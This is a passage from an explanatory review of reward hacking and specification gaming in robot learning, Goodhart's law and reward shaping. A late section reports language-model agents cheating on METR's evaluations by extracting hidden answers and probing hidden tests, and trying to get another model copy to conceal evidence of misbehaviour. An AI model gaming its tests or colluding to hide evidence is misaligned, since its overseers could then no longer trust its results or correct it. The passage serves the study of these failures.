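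They also tried gentler training, which only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved didn't work either, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. They succeeded by copying the simulator's state after each attempt, putting every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, and rendering the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing has happened.

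With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

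The correction requires training in simulation because it uses images of scenes that didn't happen, which a real camera can't take. It could also cause problems in tasks where the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer, because the new images would show the box back in its original place.

The check also depends on someone anticipating the wrong drawer as a possible outcome. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos to label the attempts, and might notice a failure that wasn't on the list. In simulation, a program can do the labelling, and it would count any unexpected behaviour as a failure without distinguishing it from the others.

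## What the cases share, how they differ and how well they are documented

Luo and colleagues published success and failure rates for the arm that opened the wrong drawer, both before and after training. Few of the other cases have such figures, and many accounts leave out how the researchers discovered the problem or what they did about it. The table compares thirteen cases, with "unknown" for details missing from the published accounts.

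| Case | Measured | Wanted | Where the gap lay | First sign | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake | Stopping distance and recorded forces | A stop within four limits | Simulator: some huge forces became zero | Near-perfect scores almost at once | Unknown |
| Falling creatures | Average ground speed | Walking | Formula: a fall counted as travel | Unknown | Letting bodies settle before the test |
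| Twitching swimmers | Distance per unit of time | Swimming | Simulator: fast motion gained energy | Unknown | A patch to the simulator |
| Flipping pole | Height of the block that started lowest | Jumping | Formula: a raised foot counted as a jump | Scores nearly ten times higher | Unknown |
| Vibrating soft robots | Distance moved | Crawling or hopping | Simulator: the floor threw sunken cells upwards | Unknown | More damping, larger bodies, new time steps |
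| Upside-down brick | Height of one point on the brick | A grasp | Formula: wrong reference point | Unknown | Unknown |
| Search drones | Total reward | Finding a shipwrecked person | Formula: leaving cost less than failing | Unknown | A much larger penalty for leaving |
| Flapping robot | Lift, by an unknown method | Flight | Observation: a push from the ground counted as lift | Unknown | Unknown |
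| Hand before the camera | A person's choice between clips | A grasp | Observation: one view without depth | Unknown | White lines in the scene |
| Wrong drawer | A reward model's score | The middle drawer open | Observation: any opened drawer scored well | The simulator's own record of the drawers | Images with other objects put back |
| Elbow walk | Speed with no foot contact | Gaits that use the legs differently | Assumption: no foot contact means no leg use | A gait in a category expected to stay empty | Nothing needed |
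| Forced gripper | Places the box reached | Moving the box without grasping | Assumption: nothing can open disabled fingers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whipping elbow | Reaching a target | Control of a healthy arm | Assumption: the main motor works | Training took five times as long | Unknown |

In the fourth column, "formula" means that the score rewarded the wrong thing under sound physics, and "simulator" means that the physics or the arithmetic was wrong. "Observation" covers sensors, people and reward models that missed something important. "Assumption" marks cases where the designer misjudged what the robot could do. Some cases could carry two labels. Feldt's overflow may also have been an observation error, and the arm's dead motor was itself a fault in the simulator.

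Only five of the accounts say what first drew attention to the exploit. In the brake and flipping-pole cases, a score looked too good. Both researchers already had some idea of a believable score, because Feldt thought the braking problem was hard and Krcah had seen his earlier creatures jump 7 cm. In the cases of the pole, the elbow walk and the whipping elbow, someone then had to watch the robot to learn what it was doing.

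An exploit that improves a score by a believable ten per cent is harder to notice. The drawer arm was nearly such a case, because its real success rate rose along with its errors. The table includes only exploits that somebody noticed, so it probably over-represents the spectacular ones.

### Why the exploit tends to come first

In most of the thirteen cases, the exploit was easier for the search to reach than the intended behaviour. A fall needs only a tall body, and a drone can leave its grid in a few moves. Suppose each new candidate has a probability *p*ₑ of stumbling on the exploit and *p*ᵢ of being a first workable version of the intended behaviour. The probability that the exploit turns up first is

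$$\frac{p_e}{p_e + p_i}$$

If one candidate in 100 finds the exploit and one in 1,000 finds the intended behaviour, the search has a 91 per cent chance of finding the exploit first. The order matters because later candidates then have to outscore the exploit, as any walker had to outscore the falling poles. The intended behaviour may therefore never develop, even if it would eventually score far higher, as stacking would have for the arm that flipped its brick.

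In an experiment recounted by Lehman and colleagues, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by expecting the opposite of its last result. Randomising the order fixed the problem. A solution that looks too small for its task is therefore suspect, though Hodjat's rule set also looked too small and was correct.

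Two cases are exceptions to this pattern. The whipping elbow was a slow and difficult way to reach a target, and the search arrived at it only because the motor that would have made the task easy was not working. The drawer arm opened the wrong drawer about as often as the right one before training, so neither outcome had much of an initial advantage.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish at least four ways this happens. They call the goal *G* and the measure *M*, and imagine a regulator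 who accepts only states where *M* exceeds some threshold. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps its top scorers selects in much the same way.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If *M* is *G* plus a random error, the highest measurements tend to belong to candidates with lucky errors. When the true values have mean μ and variance σ_G², the errors average zero with variance σ², and both are normally distributed, the expected true value of a candidate that measured *M* is

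$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma^2}\,(M - \mu)$$

Hunt, Hornby and Lohn's mechanical bird is a good match, since a candidate could record a high speed by luck. As an invented example, suppose the candidates average 18 feet per second, with a standard deviation of 1 for both the real differences between them and the errors in their recorded speeds. A candidate that recorded 20 would average only 19 on further flights. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a designer can use Bayes' rule, which gives the formula above, to work out how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect itself unavoidable with any inexact measure.

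How much selecting for a high measurement *M* harms the goal *G* depends on the rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top measurements. Simulator errors can be large enough to dominate the measurement in this way. Suppose 1,000 simulated swimmers really move at up to 1 m/s, and three of them trigger an error that adds 10 m/s to their measured speed. Those three take the top three places however badly they swim.

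*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it used to. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Feldt's simulator went wrong in a similar way. Leaving aside that the overflow gave zero only some of the time,

$$F_{recorded} = \begin{cases} F & \text{if } F \le F_{max} \\ 0 & \text{if } F > F_{max} \end{cases}$$

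Below *F*_max, a lower recorded force did mean less strain on the aircraft. Manheim and Garrabrant also include measures that rest on a simplified model, which omits terms that are small in the familiar range but large outside it. The Euler integration behind Sims's swimmers fits this description. Repeating a trial would show whether a bird had scored well by luck, but it would not reveal an overflow, because the simulator will overflow again on the same inputs.

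*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching students anything. The arm that turned its brick over did something similar, since it raised the underside without lifting the brick.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, so the falling poles and twitching swimmers don't qualify. Lehman and colleagues describe a closer match among digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria wanted to study how these organisms cope with mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation, and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test always used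 the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to do them only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Selection had produced behaviour that differed between the test and the normal environment, even though the programs could not have intended to deceive him.

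The case of the hand in front of the camera resembles a variant of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In this variant, the regulator creates an incentive and the agent responds by changing something the regulator had treated as fixed. OpenAI's researchers rewarded what looked like a grasp, and the policy earned the reward by changing what the camera could see.

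### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Goodhart's law leaves open whether some proxies are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a strict test. Write *J*₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ for which

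$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. One proxy counts only the attic, and another counts the attic and the bedroom. The last row of the table is an addition to their example.

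| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It sometimes scores a good policy and a better one equally, but it never ranks the worse one higher. If the robot may also clean a room half the time, this proxy becomes hackable. Between the first row and the last, the proxy falls from 1 to 0.5 while the true reward rises from 1 to 1.5.

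Small changes in value can matter as much. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The main theorem generalises the problem with the last row. It applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an *open set*, which roughly means that some policy's action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. Under these conditions, two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy in the set identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same total. The set of all randomised policies meets the open-set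 condition, as does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score. Excluding all the bad policies therefore doesn't avoid this result.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where *F* counts how often policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. Policies with equal reward therefore lie on straight lines, or flat surfaces in higher dimensions. If the lines for two reward functions run at different angles, there is always a direction that goes up for one and down for the other, and an open set leaves room for a small step that way. A finite set of policies may have no policy in that direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

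This doesn't apply directly to most of the cases in the table. Krcah scored the greatest height in a trial, which isn't a sum of rewards for separate steps, and Sims's search changed the body as well as the controller. The theorem also shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs that no search would find. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so a dishwashing score that ignores climate change does little harm in practice. They also write that, with some care, people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking so far.

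*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which excludes proxies that nobody would have thought reasonable. Hacking then means falling below the reference policy's true reward. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the definition, a proxy *r̃* is hackable if its best policy satisfies

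$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{ref})$$

Whether the drawer arm is a case of hacking depends on the choice of true reward. This comparison uses the policy before training as the reference and treats the policy trained with the Robometer reward model as the best under the proxy. On the real arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, so no hacking occurred if only success counts. But if opening the wrong drawer is penalised as much as opening the right one is rewarded, the true reward per 100 attempts fell from 2.5 to −6.7, so hacking did occur.

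This definition suits a robot that starts out with some competence. If a search begins with random bodies, the reference can't walk either, so a pole that falls over is no worse than the reference, even though most people would still call it an exploit.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

A stronger search might find either the intended behaviour or a better exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxies on four simulated tasks. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored the policies by the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table gives the number of proxies for which the true reward fell, and the number for which it fell suddenly at some network size.

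| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting restrictions in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in the video game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dosing insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway. If the car merges and all 20 then travel at 18 m/s, the average is 18. If it stops and the others keep going at 20 m/s, the average is 19, and one passenger never gets home. (The speeds are invented.)

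Unlike the falling poles, this exploit was harder to find than the intended behaviour. A researcher who tested only small networks would have seen a sensible policy and a rising score. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including several that led to hacking, so checking the correlation beforehand would have wrongly reassured them.

Besides network size, the precision of control and the length of training also affected the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly level. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks scored higher on both that proxy and the true reward. But some policies exploited a bug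 that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so it survived without flying.

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail. Two of the five are also debatable. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, and count as failures only because the researchers chose the cost of treatment as the true reward. The larger epidemic networks kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average, and lost reward because early restrictions are politically unpopular. The three traffic results are the strongest evidence that a tolerable proxy can become a bad one as capability increases.

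It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the experiment with current methods and changes only the agent's capability. The closest is a trial by Luo and colleagues, in which gentler training slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures but did not stop it.

### How the anecdotes came together

Lehman and colleagues published most of the evolved cases after sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen anecdote became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

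The numbers 32 and 90 can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody has a count of all the searches people ran, including the thousands that presumably went as planned. People with a good story were also more likely to answer the call, and the editors then picked the best. But Lehman and colleagues say that most such results never appear in print, because researchers treat them as obstacles, fix them and move on. The collection therefore makes the typical exploit look stranger than it is, and may leave out most of those that occurred. The editors think the gap between what people meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in the field. This is an informed impression of what surprises people, not an estimate of how often searches go wrong.

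Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, but its account of the brake wrongly places a runway machine on an aircraft carrier. Records from the time support some stories better than others. Sims's 1994 account supports his later recollections, but Feldt's 1998 article doesn't mention the overflow, and only press reports mention the books that the flapping robot climbed on.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that reported exploits have typically been benign. This is almost inevitable because most of the recorded cases took place in simulation, where crashing a bomber does no physical damage. The record therefore gives little indication of what the same exploits would do with real aircraft.

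### The story of the drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of this kind describes an experiment that apparently never took place. The fact-checking site PolitiFact traces it to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. According to the news site Verdict, Hamilton said that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", and that it killed the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to kill the threat. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) adds that, in the story, training then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's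 orders.

The Society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread widely on social media. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the Society added a correction on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact couldn't check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run, but found no evidence that the incident happened as he first described it.

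Hamilton may be right that the outcome is plausible, but it would require an unusual simulator. A learning algorithm can exploit only what the simulation contains. Someone would have had to program the operator and the tower as objects the drone could destroy, and let the drone fire once the orders stopped. The score would also have to reward destroying a missile site that the operator had told the drone to spare. The drone would then have to hit the operator by chance more than once during training before the algorithm could learn that doing so raised the score. The search drones that left their grid are a less dramatic example, but the people who built that simulation reported it themselves and gave the penalties involved.

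### What carries over to language-model agents

Language models that work as agents, writing and running code to complete a task, also exploit gaps in their scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and even the lowest has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. This is partly because only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. It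 is also because, as with the GenProg program that deleted its target files, a score means little until somebody has checked how the agent got it. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. That fits Pan and colleagues' traffic results, but the models differ in much more than capability, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate.

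The evolved cases differ from the language-model cases in what the agent can know. Sims's creatures had no access to the idea of walking, whereas a language model reads its instructions, and METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows. A creature shaped like a pole can't follow an instruction not to fall over, but a language model might follow an instruction not to look for the answers. If it looks anyway, the formula isn't solely to blame. A language model can also devise an exploit within a single attempt, without generations of selection on that task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial Goodhart out of its findings because the models it studied weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy actively. Four years later, METR reports that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and that incidents OpenAI shared included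 attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Ofria's organisms show that selection alone can produce something that looks like concealment. But they had no instructions to disobey and no way to ask for help, so the evolved cases are poor evidence about how often a language model will do either.

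## Ways to exclude unwanted solutions, and where each fails

Most designers correct the score only after seeing an exploit. Other methods are meant to exclude a family of exploits in advance, including ones nobody has thought of. None covers every kind of gap, and most would not have stopped Feldt's programs, because his simulator recorded the wrong force.

### Correcting the objective after each exploit

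Correcting the objective after each run can close any gap that somebody has noticed, and it requires no theory. Sometimes one correction is enough. Sims added only the settling period and apparently had no more trouble with falling walkers. But Krcah's first correction led to the flipping poles, and Ofria needed three versions of his test before his digital organisms stopped evading it.

Nobody can calculate the number of rounds in advance, because that would require listing every candidate that outscores the intended behaviour, and there is no general shortcut for doing so. As Lehman and colleagues point out, computer scientists have long known that for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

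Runs without an exploit give some reassurance, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose each run of the corrected search has the same probability *p* of ending in an exploit. After *n* clean runs, the highest value of *p* that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 20 runs produce no unwanted solutions, the probability that a run will produce one could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires 299 such runs, which would have taken Feldt's server almost 19 days.

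This estimate applies only to searches of the same strength. In the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, small networks merged onto the highway and larger ones stopped on the ramp, so no number of runs with the small networks would have revealed the problem. The estimate also assumes that somebody would recognise an exploit if they saw it.

A correction may also exclude only the behaviour that the designer saw. If Sims had banned somersaults, his creatures could still have fallen over without one, whereas the settling period removed most of the height that both tricks depended on.

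### Limits that a high score cannot outweigh

The reward for a legged robot is usually a weighted sum of many terms, so a large gain on one term can outweigh a loss on another. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training such robots, includes penalties for jerky commands, tilting, sliding the feet, exceeding the joint limits and touching things with the wrong part of the body. The table shows three gaits for an invented robot, with two possible penalties for each second a joint spends past its limit.

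| Gait | Reward for speed | Seconds past the limit | Total at 2 points per second | Total at 10 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Trot | 80 | 1 | 78 | 70 |
| Gallop | 120 | 8 | 104 | 40 |

With a penalty of 2 points per second, the gallop scores highest, and the robot wears out its joints. Raising the penalty to 10 points per second makes the trot score highest instead. But if a change to the legs raises the gallop's speed score to 200 points, its total at the higher penalty rises to 120, and it scores highest again.

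*Constrained optimisation* keeps the reward *r* and the cost *c* apart. The search looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where *d* is the limit on the expected cost. If the limit is one second per trial (ignoring discounting), the gallop breaks it whether it earns 120 points or 200. Eitan Altman set out the theory for problems of this kind in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

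Many algorithms solve the problem by adjusting a penalty weight λ during training. If *C* is the cost they measure and η is a small step size, they repeat

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

While the invented robot gallops, its eight seconds of overload exceed the limit, so the algorithm keeps raising the weight. The trot scores higher than the gallop once the weight passes about 5.7, or about 17 when the gallop earns 200 points. The algorithm still optimises a weighted sum, but the designer sets a limit instead of guessing the weight. The designer may find that limit in a motor's data sheet, which is not true of the number of points of speed that a second of overload is worth.

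Guessing the weights can be hard work. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier reward for natural walking, by Schumacher and colleagues, that subtracts penalties for effort and pain from a reward for speed. Its designers needed an extensive search to find its four weights. For a walker slower than the target, the speed term is

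$$r_{vel} = e^{-(v - v_{target})^2}$$

With a target speed of 1.2 m/s, standing still scores 0.24 out of a possible 1. If standing takes no effort, walking at the target speed scores higher only when its penalties for effort and pain total less than 0.76. If the designer weights those penalties too heavily, the robot will stand still.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) make a broader case for treating factors that may conflict as separate objectives. They observe that ethical, legal and safety rules all require a decision-maker to consider several such factors.

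According to *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), learned controllers for legged robots rarely account for constraints, but recent work has found that constraints improve safety and simplify reward design. *ECO* (2026) constrains the energy a humanoid uses to walk, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function.

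*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a controller for Bolt, a real two-legged robot. Its constraints limit how often a violation may occur:

$$P\,[\,c_i > 0\,] \le \epsilon_i$$

Training takes place in simulation, and a violation can end the episode. This deters violations only if continuing yields a higher score than stopping, which wasn't the case for the landers that did better by crashing. Bolt's reward is never negative, so ending an episode early can't improve its score.

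Restricting how often a robot exceeds a joint limit does not restrict how far it exceeds it. If ε is 1 per cent and the controller makes 50 decisions a second, the robot can break the limit once every two seconds and still comply, and a joint that goes 40 degrees too far counts the same as one that goes one degree too far. A limit on expected cost has a similar weakness. A robot that gallops in one trial out of eight and walks in the rest averages exactly one second past the joint limit, so it satisfies the constraint but still sometimes damages itself.

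*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning can't guarantee that a robot will stay upright and within its physical limits, either during training or afterwards. Constrained methods are meant to address this, but they still estimate constraint violations from a finite number of trials, usually in simulation.

Constraints also depend on the same measurements as the score. Feldt's four limits carried such large penalties that they were almost constraints already, and a recorded force of zero would satisfy a strict limit just as easily. The penalty for sliding feet in *Bridging the Gap* applies only while the force on the foot exceeds a threshold, so a foot that skims the ground lightly could slide without penalty. A constraint also covers only what somebody thought to list. For example, no limit on joint strain would have stopped Sims's towers from falling over.

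### Paying for progress without paying for circles

When a robot almost never reaches its goal by chance, designers often add smaller rewards to guide it, which is called *reward shaping*. These rewards can create an exploit that the original task didn't have. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

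On each lap of a circle of radius *R*, the bicycle gets about 2*R* closer to a distant goal and then 2*R* farther away. With a radius of 50 metres, it collects the reward for 100 metres of progress per lap, so ten laps earn as much as the whole journey and further laps earn more. Circling earns only 1/π (32 per cent) as much per metre as riding straight, but a bicycle that reaches the goal has no more progress to make. Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable for a bicycle, so the exploit was also easy to carry out.

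Other shaping rewards fail in the same way. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot soccer player rewarded for getting the ball. It vibrates against the ball to collect the reward repeatedly and never tries to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which might rise as the bicycle gets closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is

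$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this extra reward does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

With γ = 1 the reason is easy to see. Suppose the bicycle goes from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3 and back to state 1. Its extra reward is

$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_3)] = 0$$

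Each potential is added once and subtracted once around a closed loop, so a loop of any length gives no net reward. When the bicycle circles back to its starting point, it loses the reward it gained on the way out.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. Four states lie in a row, and reaching the goal after the last one earns 100 points. Every other step loses 1 point. The table shows the combined reward for a step to the right and a step back.

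| Extra reward | Step right | Step back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for each step right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| A potential that rises by 3 per state | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, going back and forth earns a point each time, which in a long enough trial adds up to more than the goal is worth. With the potential, it loses 2 points each time, the same as with no shaping.

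If γ is less than 1, later rewards count for less. Number the extra rewards in a trial of *T* steps from 1 to *T*. Their discounted total is

$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_T = \gamma^T\,\Phi_{end} - \Phi_{start}$$

When the potential of the final state is zero, shaping subtracts only the starting potential from the total reward. The robot can't change that starting potential, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, including the order of the bad ones.

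Potential-based shaping preserves faulty objectives as well as good ones. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm on board. In one task, the robot received a reward for staying on a marked path, and it learned to move back and forth along the straight first stretch. Its only actions were going forward, turning left and turning right, which seemed to rule this out, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating between turns.

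Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot earns 1 point for each step it spends on the path in a 200-step trial. Moving back and forth scores 200, while following the path scores 180 if the robot spends 20 steps off it at the bends. A potential that falls to zero at the end of the trial adds the same number to both scores, so moving back and forth stays 20 points ahead. Only a change to the objective could help. The robot's sensors couldn't measure how far along the path it was, which ruled out a reward for position. The correction was an extra reward for choosing to go forward.

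### What shaping does while the robot is still learning

The theorem compares finished policies, but learning can go wrong before the agent reaches a finished policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several kinds of shaping on a simulated agent that must cross a grid nine squares wide. The agent sees only a few squares around it, and a line of walls or lava with a single gap blocks its way. They did 160 runs, ten for each condition.

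Like the bicycle, the agent in 20 of those runs received a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreating, and it never learned the task. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns about 2 points after discounting, while reaching the goal in 20 steps earns about 0.8, plus at most 1 more in bonuses on a path that never retreats.

Proper potentials removed that exploit, but their effect on training depended heavily on how they measured distance to the goal. On the lava grids, a potential based on the shortest route through the gap made learning faster than no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

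The rule about final states explains how that can happen. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and let it rise towards zero at the goal. But entering lava also ends the trial, so lava has a potential of zero too. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava immediately earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The extra rewards even out over a whole trial, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely started training hasn't learned this yet. A few hundred extra deaths are harmless on a grid but would matter on a real drone, and the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer of them.

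Even with the shortest-route potential, the agent got stuck in loops and never learned in some runs on the grids with walls and the smaller field of view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward this potential gives for standing still, but changing the potential to penalize standing still did not stop the loops.

In a 2026 study of drone navigation by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate at 9 m/s was zero with rewards based on straight-line distance and 43.75 per cent with rewards based on the shortest route. Most studies of this kind don't use the exact potential-based form that the theorem requires, so the gain comes from a better measure of distance rather than from the theorem.

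*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping hardly sped up a humanoid robot's learning compared with ordinary shaping. But potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms, which makes the weights easier to choose.

Designers can't convert every bonus into a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a conversion method published in 2015 can still change the best policy, as other researchers showed in 2022. Rewards written by language models usually come with no guarantee of preserving the best policy either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says its own generated rewards lack this guarantee, and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour delaying the end of the task. A bonus given once, for reaching a milestone, can't build up this way, though it may still change which route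 scores best.

### Random physics and trials on real robots

Constraints and shaping change the formula, and they do nothing about false physics. For that, designers can vary the simulator from trial to trial. In the notation used earlier, the score becomes an average over random settings ξ:

$$\text{score}(x) = E_\xi\big[F(M(S_\xi(x)))\big]$$

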